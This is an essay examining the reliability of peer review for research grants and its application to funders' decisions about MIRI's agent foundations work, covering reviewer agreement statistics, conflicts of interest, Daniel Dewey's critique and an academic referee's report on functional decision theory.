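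The most discouraging result came from a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, in which 43 scientists reviewed 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in a detailed simulation of the agency's process. Pier's university, UW–Madison, announced that there was no agreement between reviewers who scored the same proposals.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) explained in *When zero may not be zero* why this result is easy to misread. The NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so there were no weak ones for the reviewers to agree about. Two teachers can agree about which children in a school can read and still disagree about who reads best in the top class. Erosheva and her colleagues also measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals, and found that it was above 0.6 across the full range of applications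 to the NIH and another American reviewing body. This figure seems to be for an average of about three reviews, which would put a single review at about one third.

Their criticism supports peer review as a whole, but it is less reassuring for a funder choosing among strong applicants. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. More expert reviewers did not agree more often.

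*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, close to the 0.26 found earlier at the Austrian Science Fund. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so a funder can't remove much of the noise by identifying them. Most of the variation depended on the particular proposal or on how a particular reviewer reacted to it.

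Specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. This may be because specialists noticed more to argue about or received the most complicated proposals. Reviewers with a duty to examine a proposal in depth disagreed about 6% less.

### Do good scores predict good research?

Reviewers could agree perfectly and all be wrong. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated edition of a 2015 paper by Li and Agha, covers 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Li and Agha found that, among applicants with similar records in the same field and year, a score about 10 percentile points worse went with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. So the reviewers had noticed something about the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

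In 2016, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse (*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*). Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

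Both analyses can be right. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* discusses them together and suggests that reviewers can identify the best 2% of proposals and the poor ones, but can't rank those in between. The funding cutoff usually falls within that middle group. Even reviewers' success with the top 2% might partly reflect famous scientists attracting both good scores and citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could hold a lottery among the best 20% of proposals.

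A panel might therefore have helped alignment funders reject incompetent work, but it probably couldn't have told them which of several competent agendas deserved more money. Citations are also a worse measure of success for alignment theory than for medicine, because alignment theory is meant for the builders of future AI systems.

### How many reviewers are enough?

Averaging several reviews reduces the noise, and the Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much. Let *r* be the reliability of one review. For every unit of variation in single scores, *r* comes from differences that reviewers tend to agree on, and 1 − *r* is noise. The average of *k* independent reviews keeps all of the *r* but only (1 − *r*)/*k* of the noise, so

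reliability of *k* reviewers = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The evidence from grant reviews suggests that *r* is about 0.3 or slightly lower.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average | Chance that new reviewers would reverse the decision | Best estimate after an average score of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 40% | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 28% | 7.5 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 22% | 8.1 |
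| 16 | 0.87 | 16% | 8.5 |

The third column assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the funder supports half of the agendas it considers. The last column assumes that the funder's agendas score 5 out of 10 on average. For an agenda that these reviewers scored at 9, it shows the score that a very large number of equally qualified reviewers would probably give. After a 9 from a single reviewer, the funder should expect only about 6.2, because most of the 4 points above average are probably luck.

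The formula works well on the 1981 study. *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1991) gives single-review reliabilities of 0.25 to 0.37 for the proposals in that study. Using these and the number of reviewers, the formula predicts correlations of 0.64 to 0.68 between the old and new averages, only slightly higher than the 0.60 to 0.66 that Cole, Cole and Simon found.

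### The review of logical induction

In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised MIRI's yearly funding from $500,000 to $1.25 million, partly because of one very positive review of logical induction. If it had picked the reviewer at random from equally qualified people, the first row of the table would apply, and Open Philanthropy should have moved only about 30% of the way from its opinion of typical research to the reviewer's opinion of this result.

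But the choice may not have been random. Open Philanthropy said it had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited, so it may have paid special attention to this person because they were excited. It didn't say how many people it had asked about logical induction. Suppose that one qualified reviewer in ten would love any clever paper on the subject. A funder who asks one reviewer then has a 10% chance of getting a rave review even if the paper has little value, and asking ten raises the chance of getting at least one to 65%. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that the funder averages all the reviews. In Open Philanthropy's defence, no academic saw logical induction during the 2016 review, so the academics' earlier lack of excitement was about other work.

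The reviewer, whom at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers admired, also wasn't independent of the people already involved. People with a shared background tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an extreme example in which nine AI judges shared so many errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. If human reviewers from one circle overlapped that much, asking nine of them instead of one would raise reliability from 0.30 to about 0.46, while nine independent reviewers would raise it to 0.79. A funder who measured agreement within the circle wouldn't notice the problem, because shared mistakes raise agreement just as accurate judgment does.

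On the other hand, this reviewer may have been much better than average. If their judgement had a reliability of 0.6, one review from them would be as reliable as three or four ordinary ones combined. Reliability that high is plausible for someone who spent weeks on the proofs, but the studies of expertise give little reason to assume it.

It is also unclear whether 0.3 is the right number for work like MIRI's. Agreement could be higher because referees can check proofs, or lower because they have no shared standard for what counts as progress. The 2016 review is the only direct evidence, and it is limited. The two academics who read *Inductive Coherence* had similar opinions of it, as did the two who read the online-learning paper, but the reviews of Kosoy's draft were very mixed.

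MIRI would probably have had its grant renewed even with a different reviewer, since Open Philanthropy had already said there was a strong chance of renewal. The increase depended more on the reviewer. Three more years at the old rate would have cost $1.5 million, so as much as $2.25 million of the $3.75 million grant may have depended on who wrote the review. The true figure is probably lower, because Open Philanthropy had another reason for the increase: it was less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI. Still, the increase was quite likely arbitrary, because a reviewer as unexcited as most of the earlier ones would have left Open Philanthropy without its main new evidence for it. The 2016 decision drew on a dozen people, and replacing any one of them would have changed little.

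At 100 hours each and $100 an hour, seven more reviewers would have cost $70,000, or less than 2% of the grant. Finding seven qualified people would have been harder than paying them, but even three more would have raised the reliability from 0.30 to 0.63, if they were independent and *r* really is 0.3.

### Should a funder follow the enthusiast?

A funder who believes in hits-based giving can reasonably reply that a brilliant idea may excite only one reviewer, and that averaging the reviews would keep it from being funded.

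Whether the reply is right depends on a few numbers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agendas would lead to a breakthrough. Five independent reviewers read every agenda, and each loves half of those 10 and 5% of the rest. The last column shows what happens if the funder replaces one of the five with an undiscerning reviewer who loves half of all agendas.

| When the funder pays | Breakthroughs (of 10) | Other agendas (of 990) | Other agendas with one undiscerning reviewer |
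|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer loves the agenda | 9.7 | 224 | 587 |
| At least three reviewers love it | 5 | 1 | 7 |

Funding every proposal that at least one reviewer is enthusiastic about finds nearly five more breakthroughs than funding only those a majority supports, but it requires about 228 more grants. It is therefore the better rule if a breakthrough is worth more than about 49 grants. A funder who hopes to help prevent a global catastrophe could easily value a breakthrough that highly.

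One bad reviewer can also do much more damage under this rule. The undiscerning reviewer adds about six failures when a majority decides, but more than 360 when the funder follows any enthusiast. A breakthrough would then have to be worth about 125 grants to justify the rule. If the funder consulted only the undiscerning reviewer, it would fund half of the breakthroughs and half of everything else, which is no better than a coin toss.

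A funder should follow an enthusiastic reviewer when success would make up for many failures and there is good reason to think the enthusiasm is well founded. A reviewer who understands a technical point the others missed is a much better guide than one who has the same information but different taste. Open Philanthropy didn't publish the review, so outsiders can't tell which kind it found.

The argument is also a stronger case for many bets than for one large bet. The $3.75 million could have paid for seven grants of the size MIRI received in 2016, each backed by a different enthusiast, if Open Philanthropy could find seven agendas worth the risk.

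A funder can act on a reviewer's enthusiasm and still ask other people to look for serious errors. For papers that went to two committees in 2021, NeurIPS accepted any that either committee wanted, unless someone found a fatal flaw. The conference gained 92 papers that it would otherwise have rejected, and turned down only four because of fatal flaws. Open Philanthropy could have asked two or three more researchers whether logical induction had a fatal flaw, without requiring them to be enthusiastic about it. This would have protected the funder against a mistaken proof, though not against a correct theorem that never helps anyone build a safe AI system.

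There is some evidence that people who overrule a panel can choose well. Li and Agha found that about 1% of the NIH's grants had scores so poor that the agency must have made an exception for them. These grants did better than their scores implied, so the NIH's programme officers seem to have recognised something the reviewers missed. But the officers made such exceptions very rarely, and over three decades there were enough of them for researchers to check the results. Open Philanthropy's reviewer has no public track record of this kind, and nobody outside the organisation can compile one without knowing who the reviewer was.

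## Did reviewers close to the researchers judge better, or only more favourably?

A reviewer who knows a group of researchers well usually understands their work better than a stranger would, but may also like them, share their assumptions or want their field to grow. Understanding and favouritism can both produce a favourable review, but favouritism raises the scores of good and bad work alike, while understanding raises the scores of good work and lowers those of bad work.

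A simple equation separates them. Let *C* be 1 for a close reviewer and 0 for a distant one, and let *Q* be how much better the work is than average:

score = *a* + *bC* + *cQ* + *dCQ*

Here *b* is favouritism (or extra strictness, if negative) and *d* is the extra understanding that comes with closeness. A funder who sees that insiders give higher scores on average learns something about *b* but nothing about *d*. Estimating *d* requires an independent measure of quality, which most studies of peer review lack.

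### Grant panels, blind reviews and co-authors

The economist Danielle Li found such a measure for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), an early version of her study, she linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that assessed them. She counted a committee member as close to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

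Good scientists get cited more, so simply comparing applicants whom reviewers had cited with those they hadn't would confuse quality with favouritism. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years and have more influence, and temporary members, who join as needed. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. This comparison is fair if permanent and temporary members tend to cite equally good applicants. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* supports this assumption by showing that applicants cited by two permanent members, two temporary members or one of each were of statistically similar quality.

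Li also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. NIH applicants often apply with research that is nearly finished and publish it whether or not they get the grant. She therefore matched the titles of applications to papers the applicants published soon afterwards, too early for the grant to have affected them, and counted those papers' citations.

Li found that reviewers close to the applicants judged both better and more favourably. In the draft, each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, give the published figure as 2.2%. But funding decisions tracked quality over 50% more closely when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area. The published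 version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

Li also models why a committee might follow advice it knows to be biased. In the model, an expert sees a proposal's value more clearly than the committee does but gets a private benefit if the money goes to the expert's own area. In an invented example, proposals' values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the expert sees each value exactly, and the committee could get a value of 6 by spending the money elsewhere.

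| Expert's bias | Recommends anything worth more than | Average value of what the expert recommends | Share of the benefit of unbiased advice lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 0% |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 6% |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 56% |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 100% |

A small bias does very little harm, because the undeserving proposals that get through are nearly good enough. The harm grows with the square of the bias. When the bias exceeds 4 points, the committee does better to ignore the expert.

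Li's result is less reassuring for alignment funders than for the NIH. The NIH committees she studied had roughly 25 to 50 members, which limited the harm one partisan could do. She also measured quality largely by citations, many of which come from the same research community as the friendly reviewers, so some of what looks like better judgement may be insiders correctly predicting what other insiders will cite.

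People who know a subject well can also be harder on it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at an American medical school for research on hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals to review, and hid everyone's names. They measured how close a reviewer was to a proposal by comparing its subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers.

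The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point out of ten lower than the most distant reviewers did, a large gap given that all the scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws, while everyone can see a proposal's attractions. They had no measure of true quality, so the experts may have been too harsh or the others too easily impressed. The most novel proposals also got lower scores. This might help explain the cool reception of research as unusual as MIRI's, although Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average.

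Li's committee members knew whose applications they were reading, and the medical school's reviewers did not. Perhaps knowing the subject makes reviewers stricter and knowing the people makes them kinder. Teplitskiy and colleagues' results suggest a third factor. They studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. They measured how close each reviewer was to a manuscript's authors by counting steps in the co-author network, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Reviewers scored manuscripts about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were.

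Teplitskiy and colleagues think close reviewers were more favourable because researchers who are near each other in the network often belong to the same school of thought, so they find each other's methods and assumptions more convincing. They couldn't tell whether the close reviewers were too generous or the distant ones too severe. Favours between friends can't easily explain the difference, because co-authors' co-authors were also more favourable than people further away, and neither group had much to gain. A journal that excludes only an author's friends will leave most of the effect in place.

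Authors seem to know who will like their work. *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, another study of neuroscience papers at *PLOS ONE*, cites several earlier studies in which reviewers the authors suggested were more positive than those the editors chose. Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* describes research that found similar behaviour in academic selection committees. Candidates were significantly more likely to succeed if their work resembled a committee member's, regardless of the quality of their publications.

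These studies don't clearly predict whether Open Philanthropy's 2016 review would favour MIRI, because the four technical advisers shared MIRI's concern about AI risk but mostly preferred safety research closer to machine learning.

### Daniel Dewey's hundred hours

Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, was unusually close to MIRI for a funder's employee. He had worked with MIRI before and knew alignment research from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He remained doubtful about MIRI's agenda after spending about 100 hours on it, which is not what we would expect if closeness mainly produced favouritism.

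He gave his reasons in a public write-up in 2017. It dealt with MIRI's attempt to describe, completely and from first principles, how an ideal AI system would reason and make decisions. Dewey said he had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp argument for this work, and that he and his colleagues had drafted several detailed versions of one without finding them persuasive. He fell back on a simpler version:

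1. Advanced AI will have an enormous impact, and at some point people may no longer be able to intervene.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes could be catastrophic.
4. So designers need to understand the foundations first.

Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that people should worry about any advanced system they couldn't confidently call aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide that confidence.

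His first doubt was whether it would apply to real systems at all, and he put the chance that it would at about 25%. He had found no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in one. Theories very close to MIRI's, such as Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, had existed for years without anyone applying them this way. Real systems would have to approximate the ideal, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

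He also thought that good basic science of AI would have won over more AI researchers. These doubts left him with a credence of about 20% that the work, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned systems if there were little other alignment research. His preferred alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of, which he thought about 75% likely to be more promising than MIRI's approach. If it worked, MIRI's theory would add little. That lowered his credence to about 10%, the figure he considered relevant to funding.

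Dewey anticipated the best objection to his second argument. He believed MIRI's work on decision theory was an important advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers supported it, and he blamed their indifference on social barriers and poor communication. AI researchers might be ignoring MIRI's other work for the same reasons. He rejected the parallel because a few philosophers he trusted had studied the decision theory seriously and thought well of it, and he knew of nothing comparable for MIRI's other work. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his conclusion depend on a handful of private conversations.

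Replying for MIRI, Nate Soares compared the mistakes that worried him to a small decision that the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text. That choice still causes security flaws. Soares expected some early design choices to make a system extremely hard to align, and he didn't think engineers could improvise a solution late in development. He didn't expect every bug to be fatal, though, and thought a flawed system would most likely just fail to work.

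Soares responded to the lack of precedents by citing the basic theory of Bayes, Shannon and Turing. He thought Solomonoff-style theory had had little influence partly because it combined ideas that researchers already used. His examples show that theory can help engineers, but they don't fully address Dewey's complaint, which was about complete descriptions of ideal agents in particular. Shannon's theory of communication was useful to engineers who had no such description.

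Dewey had asked MIRI which specific failures would happen if nobody understood, say, how to reason about unproved mathematics. Soares later wrote that he should have rejected the question. MIRI expected its theory to help with many kinds of failure at once, as understanding an engine better helps with most breakdowns, so few of its research problems matched a particular disaster. That may well be true of basic research, but it leaves a funder with very little to check.

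Soares was surprised by the gap between Dewey's outlook and MIRI's. He hadn't expected Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt to share MIRI's outlook, because MIRI had hardly discussed its reasoning with them. He took the gap with Dewey as a sign that MIRI's way of choosing problems was much less obvious to capable people than he had thought. He also blamed himself. When Dewey wrote up his understanding midway through the review, the draft revealed many misunderstandings, and Soares had assumed that such a check wouldn't be necessary.

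A long-standing critic of MIRI drew a harsher conclusion. He could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda. If even Dewey couldn't understand the case, he wrote, MIRI looked more like a mystical tradition than a research group, and the more likely explanation was that the research wasn't very good. Soares answered that the case for basic research is much harder to convey than the case for worrying about AI. There were no textbooks or courses for it, and he expected explanations to improve.

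The critic is right that a friendly reviewer's doubts count for more than a stranger's. But by Soares's account, Dewey spent some of his 100 hours studying positions that MIRI didn't hold, which makes the total less impressive. If Soares is right that the two sides never properly understood each other, the review is better evidence that MIRI couldn't explain its agenda than that the agenda was bad.

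Closeness affected Dewey's judgement more subtly. He wrote that the enthusiasm of MIRI's researchers, whom he considered thoughtful and aligned with Open Philanthropy's values, significantly raised the minimum credence he would give their work. He thought it would be wrong to put only a 1% chance on their being closer to the truth than he was. For a funder, going from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected value by ten, and part of that increase came from trust in people he knew. This trust might be good judgement, because the same people had recognised the importance of AI risk early, but it would look the same if it were favouritism.

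Dewey's view didn't determine the funding either. Dewey, the staff member who had studied the agenda longest, thought MIRI was about the right size to keep this research going and was ambivalent about paying to expand it. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy raised its yearly support by a factor of two and a half. The increase didn't strictly contradict his view, because MIRI could spend the money on other work, but he had not made a case for growth.

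### The most optimistic adviser

Paul Christiano had worked on these questions the longest of the four technical advisers, and he usually thought best of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and have a better sense of how MIRI's research could help. A sceptic would say that he had collaborated with MIRI and belonged to a similar school of thought.

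Even if optimism had nothing to do with experience, the most experienced of four advisers would be the most optimistic one time in four, so the coincidence is less surprising than it seems. People also spend years on a topic because they already find it promising, so a field's veterans will include few of those who looked at it early and left.

Dewey, like Christiano, had both ties to MIRI and a background in alignment, yet he was sceptical. This counts against the idea that either ties or background alone produces optimism. Christiano had certainly thought about the subject for longer, and perhaps 100 hours was too little. Two people are too few to show whether reviewers close to the researchers judged better or only more favourably.

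Christiano's own interests give a better test. He was developing a rival approach, so he had a reason to mark MIRI down if he wanted to promote his own research. Dewey's main argument against needing MIRI's work was the promise of training systems to reason in ways humans would approve of, and he relied heavily on Christiano's writing for it. Yet Christiano thought better of MIRI than the other advisers did. That makes simple self-interest an unlikely explanation and suggests that he could appreciate work he didn't plan to do himself.

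Christiano may still have shared a school of thought with the researchers. His later work at ARC on heuristic arguments starts from the question of how confident to be in unproved mathematical statements, which is also the question behind logical induction. He evidently found that kind of problem worth years of work, but this could be because he saw its value as an expert or because he had a taste for it.

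The advisers' reviews and their discussion with staff once offered better evidence. If Christiano understood MIRI's work unusually well, he should have distinguished its stronger papers from its weaker ones more sharply than the other advisers did, and had reasons that could persuade them. Open Philanthropy published the reviews without names, so outsiders can't compare his with the rest. The advisers and staff discussed MIRI's research for a whole day, and Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced of its value, although it treated Christiano's optimism as a reason to doubt its own assessment. That seems about right, because one informed reviewer's dissent is a good reason to keep the option of funding open but not to quadruple the funding.

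### The 2016 forecast

The advisers did reach a strong consensus on one point in 2016, that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, a period now half over. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

The forecast is conditional, and the advisers didn't publish a probability for the condition. Deep learning has advanced very fast in 2025 and 2026, and the condition now looks far more likely to be met than most people would have thought in 2016. The advisers' opinion about the deep-learning case therefore matters more now, although this doesn't show that they were right about MIRI.

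Suppose someone had given the work a 3% chance of proving useful if transformative AI came soon through deep learning, and a 20% chance otherwise. If the first case has a 30% chance, the overall chance of usefulness is about 15%. If the chance of the first case rises to 80%, the overall chance falls to about 6%. Dewey's own estimate would probably have fallen too, because he said that a large part of his credence came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the systems of 2017. But the fall depends entirely on the 3% estimate, which progress in AI can't confirm.

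To check Dewey's 10%, someone would have to look at whether the theory has helped. No AI developer is publicly known to have used logical induction, or MIRI's work on self-trust, to make a deep-learning system safer. The advisers would have expected this, but so would many people who believed in the research, since MIRI meant it for systems more capable than any that existed. If work that will eventually prove useful had a 30% chance of being visibly used by now, ten years without visible use should lower the 10% only to about 7%.

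The alternative Dewey preferred has had more obvious success. Training on human feedback, a close relative of it, is now a standard part of building AI assistants, so he was right that such methods would apply to real systems. But MIRI worried that they would fail in systems much more capable than their designers, and their wide use doesn't show that they are safe there. MIRI's decision to close its agent foundations team in 2024 doesn't settle the comparison either, because MIRI had lost hope that alignment research in general would succeed in time, including the research Dewey preferred.

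Dewey also made a prediction that people could still test. If a lack of basic theory was going to cause many unforeseen problems, he expected some of them to appear early, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and researchers to notice the connection. Current AI systems do sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't intend, but this would count in MIRI's favour only if someone showed that a better theory of ideal reasoning would have prevented a particular failure.

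Some advisers also thought that versions of MIRI's direction could have significant value if people pursued them effectively. ARC's attempt to estimate what neural networks will do without running them may be such a version, because it applies a question about unproved mathematics to deep learning systems. If it succeeds, the advisers will have been too pessimistic about the problem MIRI's papers addressed, even though they were right about the papers themselves.

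### What funders did about conflicts of interest

Open Philanthropy's main precaution in 2016 was to steer the review away from older MIRI papers that Christiano might have worked on. This let it use his knowledge without having him judge his own research, and Li's results suggest that this is a better policy than excluding him altogether.

But the rule covered only papers, not people. MIRI's request for confidentiality left Christiano and Dewey as the only reviewers of logical induction, and both had worked with MIRI before. So the least independent pair of reviewers assessed the result MIRI valued most. They may also have been the two people best able to follow it, but readers can't tell from the published record whether they were well informed, partial or both.

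Open Philanthropy also had its reviewers write their assessments before the advisers and staff met, so that the best-informed person couldn't shape everyone's first impression. It let MIRI's staff read the grant write-up before publication, which helps to catch errors but may soften criticism. The published version was still critical enough to suggest that MIRI had no veto.

One of Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the grant was that MIRI seemed particularly well aligned with its values, especially on effective altruism. There is a decent argument for this criterion, because a grantee who shares the funder's aims needs less supervision. But it gives members of the same community an advantage that has little to do with their theorems. Conflict-of-interest rules can't remove that advantage, even if everyone follows them, because the preference is part of how the funder chooses grantees.

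Readers need both the reviewers' names and their reasons to judge whether a tie affected a review. Open Philanthropy published most of the 2016 reviews without names and withheld the decisive review in 2017, while SFF names most of its recommenders but doesn't publish their reasons.

In 2023 a critic complained that strong connections with Open Philanthropy's staff greatly improved a technical alignment group's chances of funding and seemed almost necessary. As evidence, the critic listed well-funded groups, all in the San Francisco Bay Area. The critic wanted Open Philanthropy to spread decisions across many more grantmakers and to publish the share of its money in each area that went to groups whose leaders had close personal ties to its staff.

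Others replied that the list was incomplete, and that people who work on AI safety tend to move to Berkeley to be near colleagues. Grantmakers and grantees then share offices, friends and parties, so a strict ban on grants between people with personal ties would exclude much of the field. One person who replied suspected that adding grantmakers might not help, because the new ones would come from the same circle. ARC doesn't fit the critic's argument well. Its founder had advised Open Philanthropy for years, yet by one count ARC received only $265,000 in 2021 and 2022, when several other groups received more than $1 million, though it may have asked for less.

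A map of the winners can't show favouritism, because a funder that judged perfectly would also fund mostly Berkeley groups if the best researchers had moved there. The critic would need to compare connected and unconnected applicants of similar quality. Li could detect an effect of 2% or 3% at the NIH because she had almost 100,000 applications. If an alignment funder received 200, half of them from people with ties, and approved about half of the total, luck alone would typically move the gap between the two groups' approval rates by about 7 percentage points. With so few applications, the critic could detect very heavy favouritism but not an effect as small as the NIH's.

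The American Economic Association reports Li's warning about another harm, which such a comparison wouldn't show: a field that looks like a club may put off people at the wrong institutions before they apply. Publishing the proportion of money that goes to close contacts, as the critic proposes, would at least let outsiders judge how much of a club the field is. It would also be easier to do without exposing anyone's private life than attaching a list of ties to each review, because in a field this small such a list would often identify the reviewer.

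## What did academic referees say when the work reached them?

Much theoretical alignment research never went through a journal, but academic referees have reviewed more of it than people tend to assume. They judged its proofs, novelty and links to earlier literature, but not whether the agenda would make AI systems safer.

### From draft to publication

MIRI's *Revisions*, a list of papers it edited substantially after release, includes a 2015 technical report on how AI systems could learn human values, which appeared at a workshop at a large AI conference a year later. MIRI also reworked a 2015 paper on unproved mathematics for a conference on artificial general intelligence. Such venues differ greatly in strictness. Workshop organizers often value a good discussion more than a finished result, so even a long list of publications can have received very little scrutiny.

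The table follows some of the better-known work from MIRI and ARC. Functional decision theory is MIRI's account of rational choice.

| Work | First public version | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations agenda | December 2014 | Chapter in an edited book, May 2017 |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | 2016 | A leading AI conference accepted it the same year |
| Logical induction | August 2016 | Short version at a 2017 conference; MIRI lists only preprints of the full paper |
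| Functional decision theory, shorter paper | March 2017 | *The Journal of Philosophy*, May 2020 |
| Functional decision theory, longer paper | October 2017 | A philosophy journal rejected it |
| ARC's paper on hidden triggers | 2024 | Theory conference, 2025 |
| ARC's paper on rare outputs | 2024 | Machine learning conference, 2025 |

The grain of truth paper had an easy route to an academic audience because game theorists already cared about the problem. Suppose two programs play a game repeatedly and each tries to learn the other's strategy. A Bayesian learner will succeed if it gives some probability to its opponent's actual strategy, which game theorists call having a grain of truth. But a program that considers every computable strategy is not itself computable, so two such programs would not consider each other's strategies.

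Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed a larger list that includes the learners themselves. They used an imaginary oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. It answers at random when a definite answer would produce a contradiction. A referee with no opinion about AI risk could look up the earlier impossibility results and check that the construction avoids them.

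Logical induction was harder to place. In 2016 MIRI said it was submitting the result to journals, but the refereed version is a short paper in the proceedings of a 2017 conference on rationality and knowledge. The full paper is more than 100 pages long. Conference referees rarely have time to check that much mathematics, so their acceptance is decent evidence that the idea is coherent and interesting, but weaker evidence that every proof is right.

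In 2023 the same conference series published a related theory about agents that have to act as well as predict. Such an agent keeps testing every hypothesis it can compute efficiently, and follows the ones that lead to the rewards they predict. So this kind of work had a small academic audience.

### A referee's report on functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The usual rival, causal decision theory, compares the consequences of the acts now available.

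Causal decision theory and functional decision theory can disagree about blackmail. In an invented example, a blackmailer demands $1,000, and exposure would cost the victim $20,000. The blackmailer predicts people well, and sends a letter to 95% of those who would pay but only 1% of those who would refuse. People who would pay lose $950 on average, while people who would refuse lose $200. But someone who has already received the letter loses $1,000 by paying and $20,000 by refusing. Causal decision theory recommends paying because that loses less once the letter has arrived, while functional decision theory recommends refusing because people who would refuse lose less on average.

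A philosophy journal sent the paper to Schwarz, who works on decision theory and later made the main points of his report public in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He finds the theory's advice about blackmail insane, but did not consider this a reason to reject the paper: "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers." He asked whether the paper made a significant point, was clearly written, dealt correctly with the existing literature and supported its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought it made a significant point but failed to meet the other three standards.

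One complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares often wrote as if two different questions were the same. When a man receives a blackmail letter, one question is what will happen if he refuses, and the answer is that he will be exposed. Another is what would have happened if his decision theory recommended refusing, and the answer is that the letter would probably never have come. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory depends on the second question.

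They also didn't explain how to answer it. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so if it outputs "refuse" in some situation, supposing that it outputs "pay" there is like supposing that 7 is even. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so paying would lead to both safety and ruin. Yudkowsky and Soares did acknowledge this as the main open question for their theory.

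Some of the other complaints needed a specialist:

- Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could easily adapt a well-known theorem supporting causal decision theory. Schwarz looked it up and argued that their theory conflicts with the first two points in its statement.
- They said that agents who follow their theory do better than others, but had no measure of "better" that a supporter of a rival theory would accept.
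- They didn't mention Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" or David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, although both closely resemble their proposal and start from similar cases.

The missing literature also mattered to funders. In 2017 Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with an important advance in philosophy for its work on decision theory. A funder who believes this should want to know how much of the advance Fisher and Gauthier had already made, but nobody who relied on MIRI's paper would have known to ask. The answer may still be favourable to MIRI, since work that resembles earlier work can add to it.

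Schwarz recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round of review and still had serious problems. He thought it could probably have been published eventually, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. In his view, the editors rejected it mainly because of its presentation, not because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

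He came closest to the question that matters for AI in his own commentary, separate from the complaints he listed from his report. He wrote that if he wanted to build a successful agent, he would keep causal decision theory and change what the agent cares about. In the example above, a victim who follows causal decision theory will still refuse the blackmailer if his pride makes refusal worth more than $19,000 to him.

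This is a real challenge to the claim that AI designers need functional decision theory. MIRI could answer that adjusting an agent's goals to make it a better negotiator may spoil the goals its designers wanted it to have. That argument would interest a funder far more than the missing citations would, but a philosophy journal had no reason to pursue it.

### The same theory in another journal

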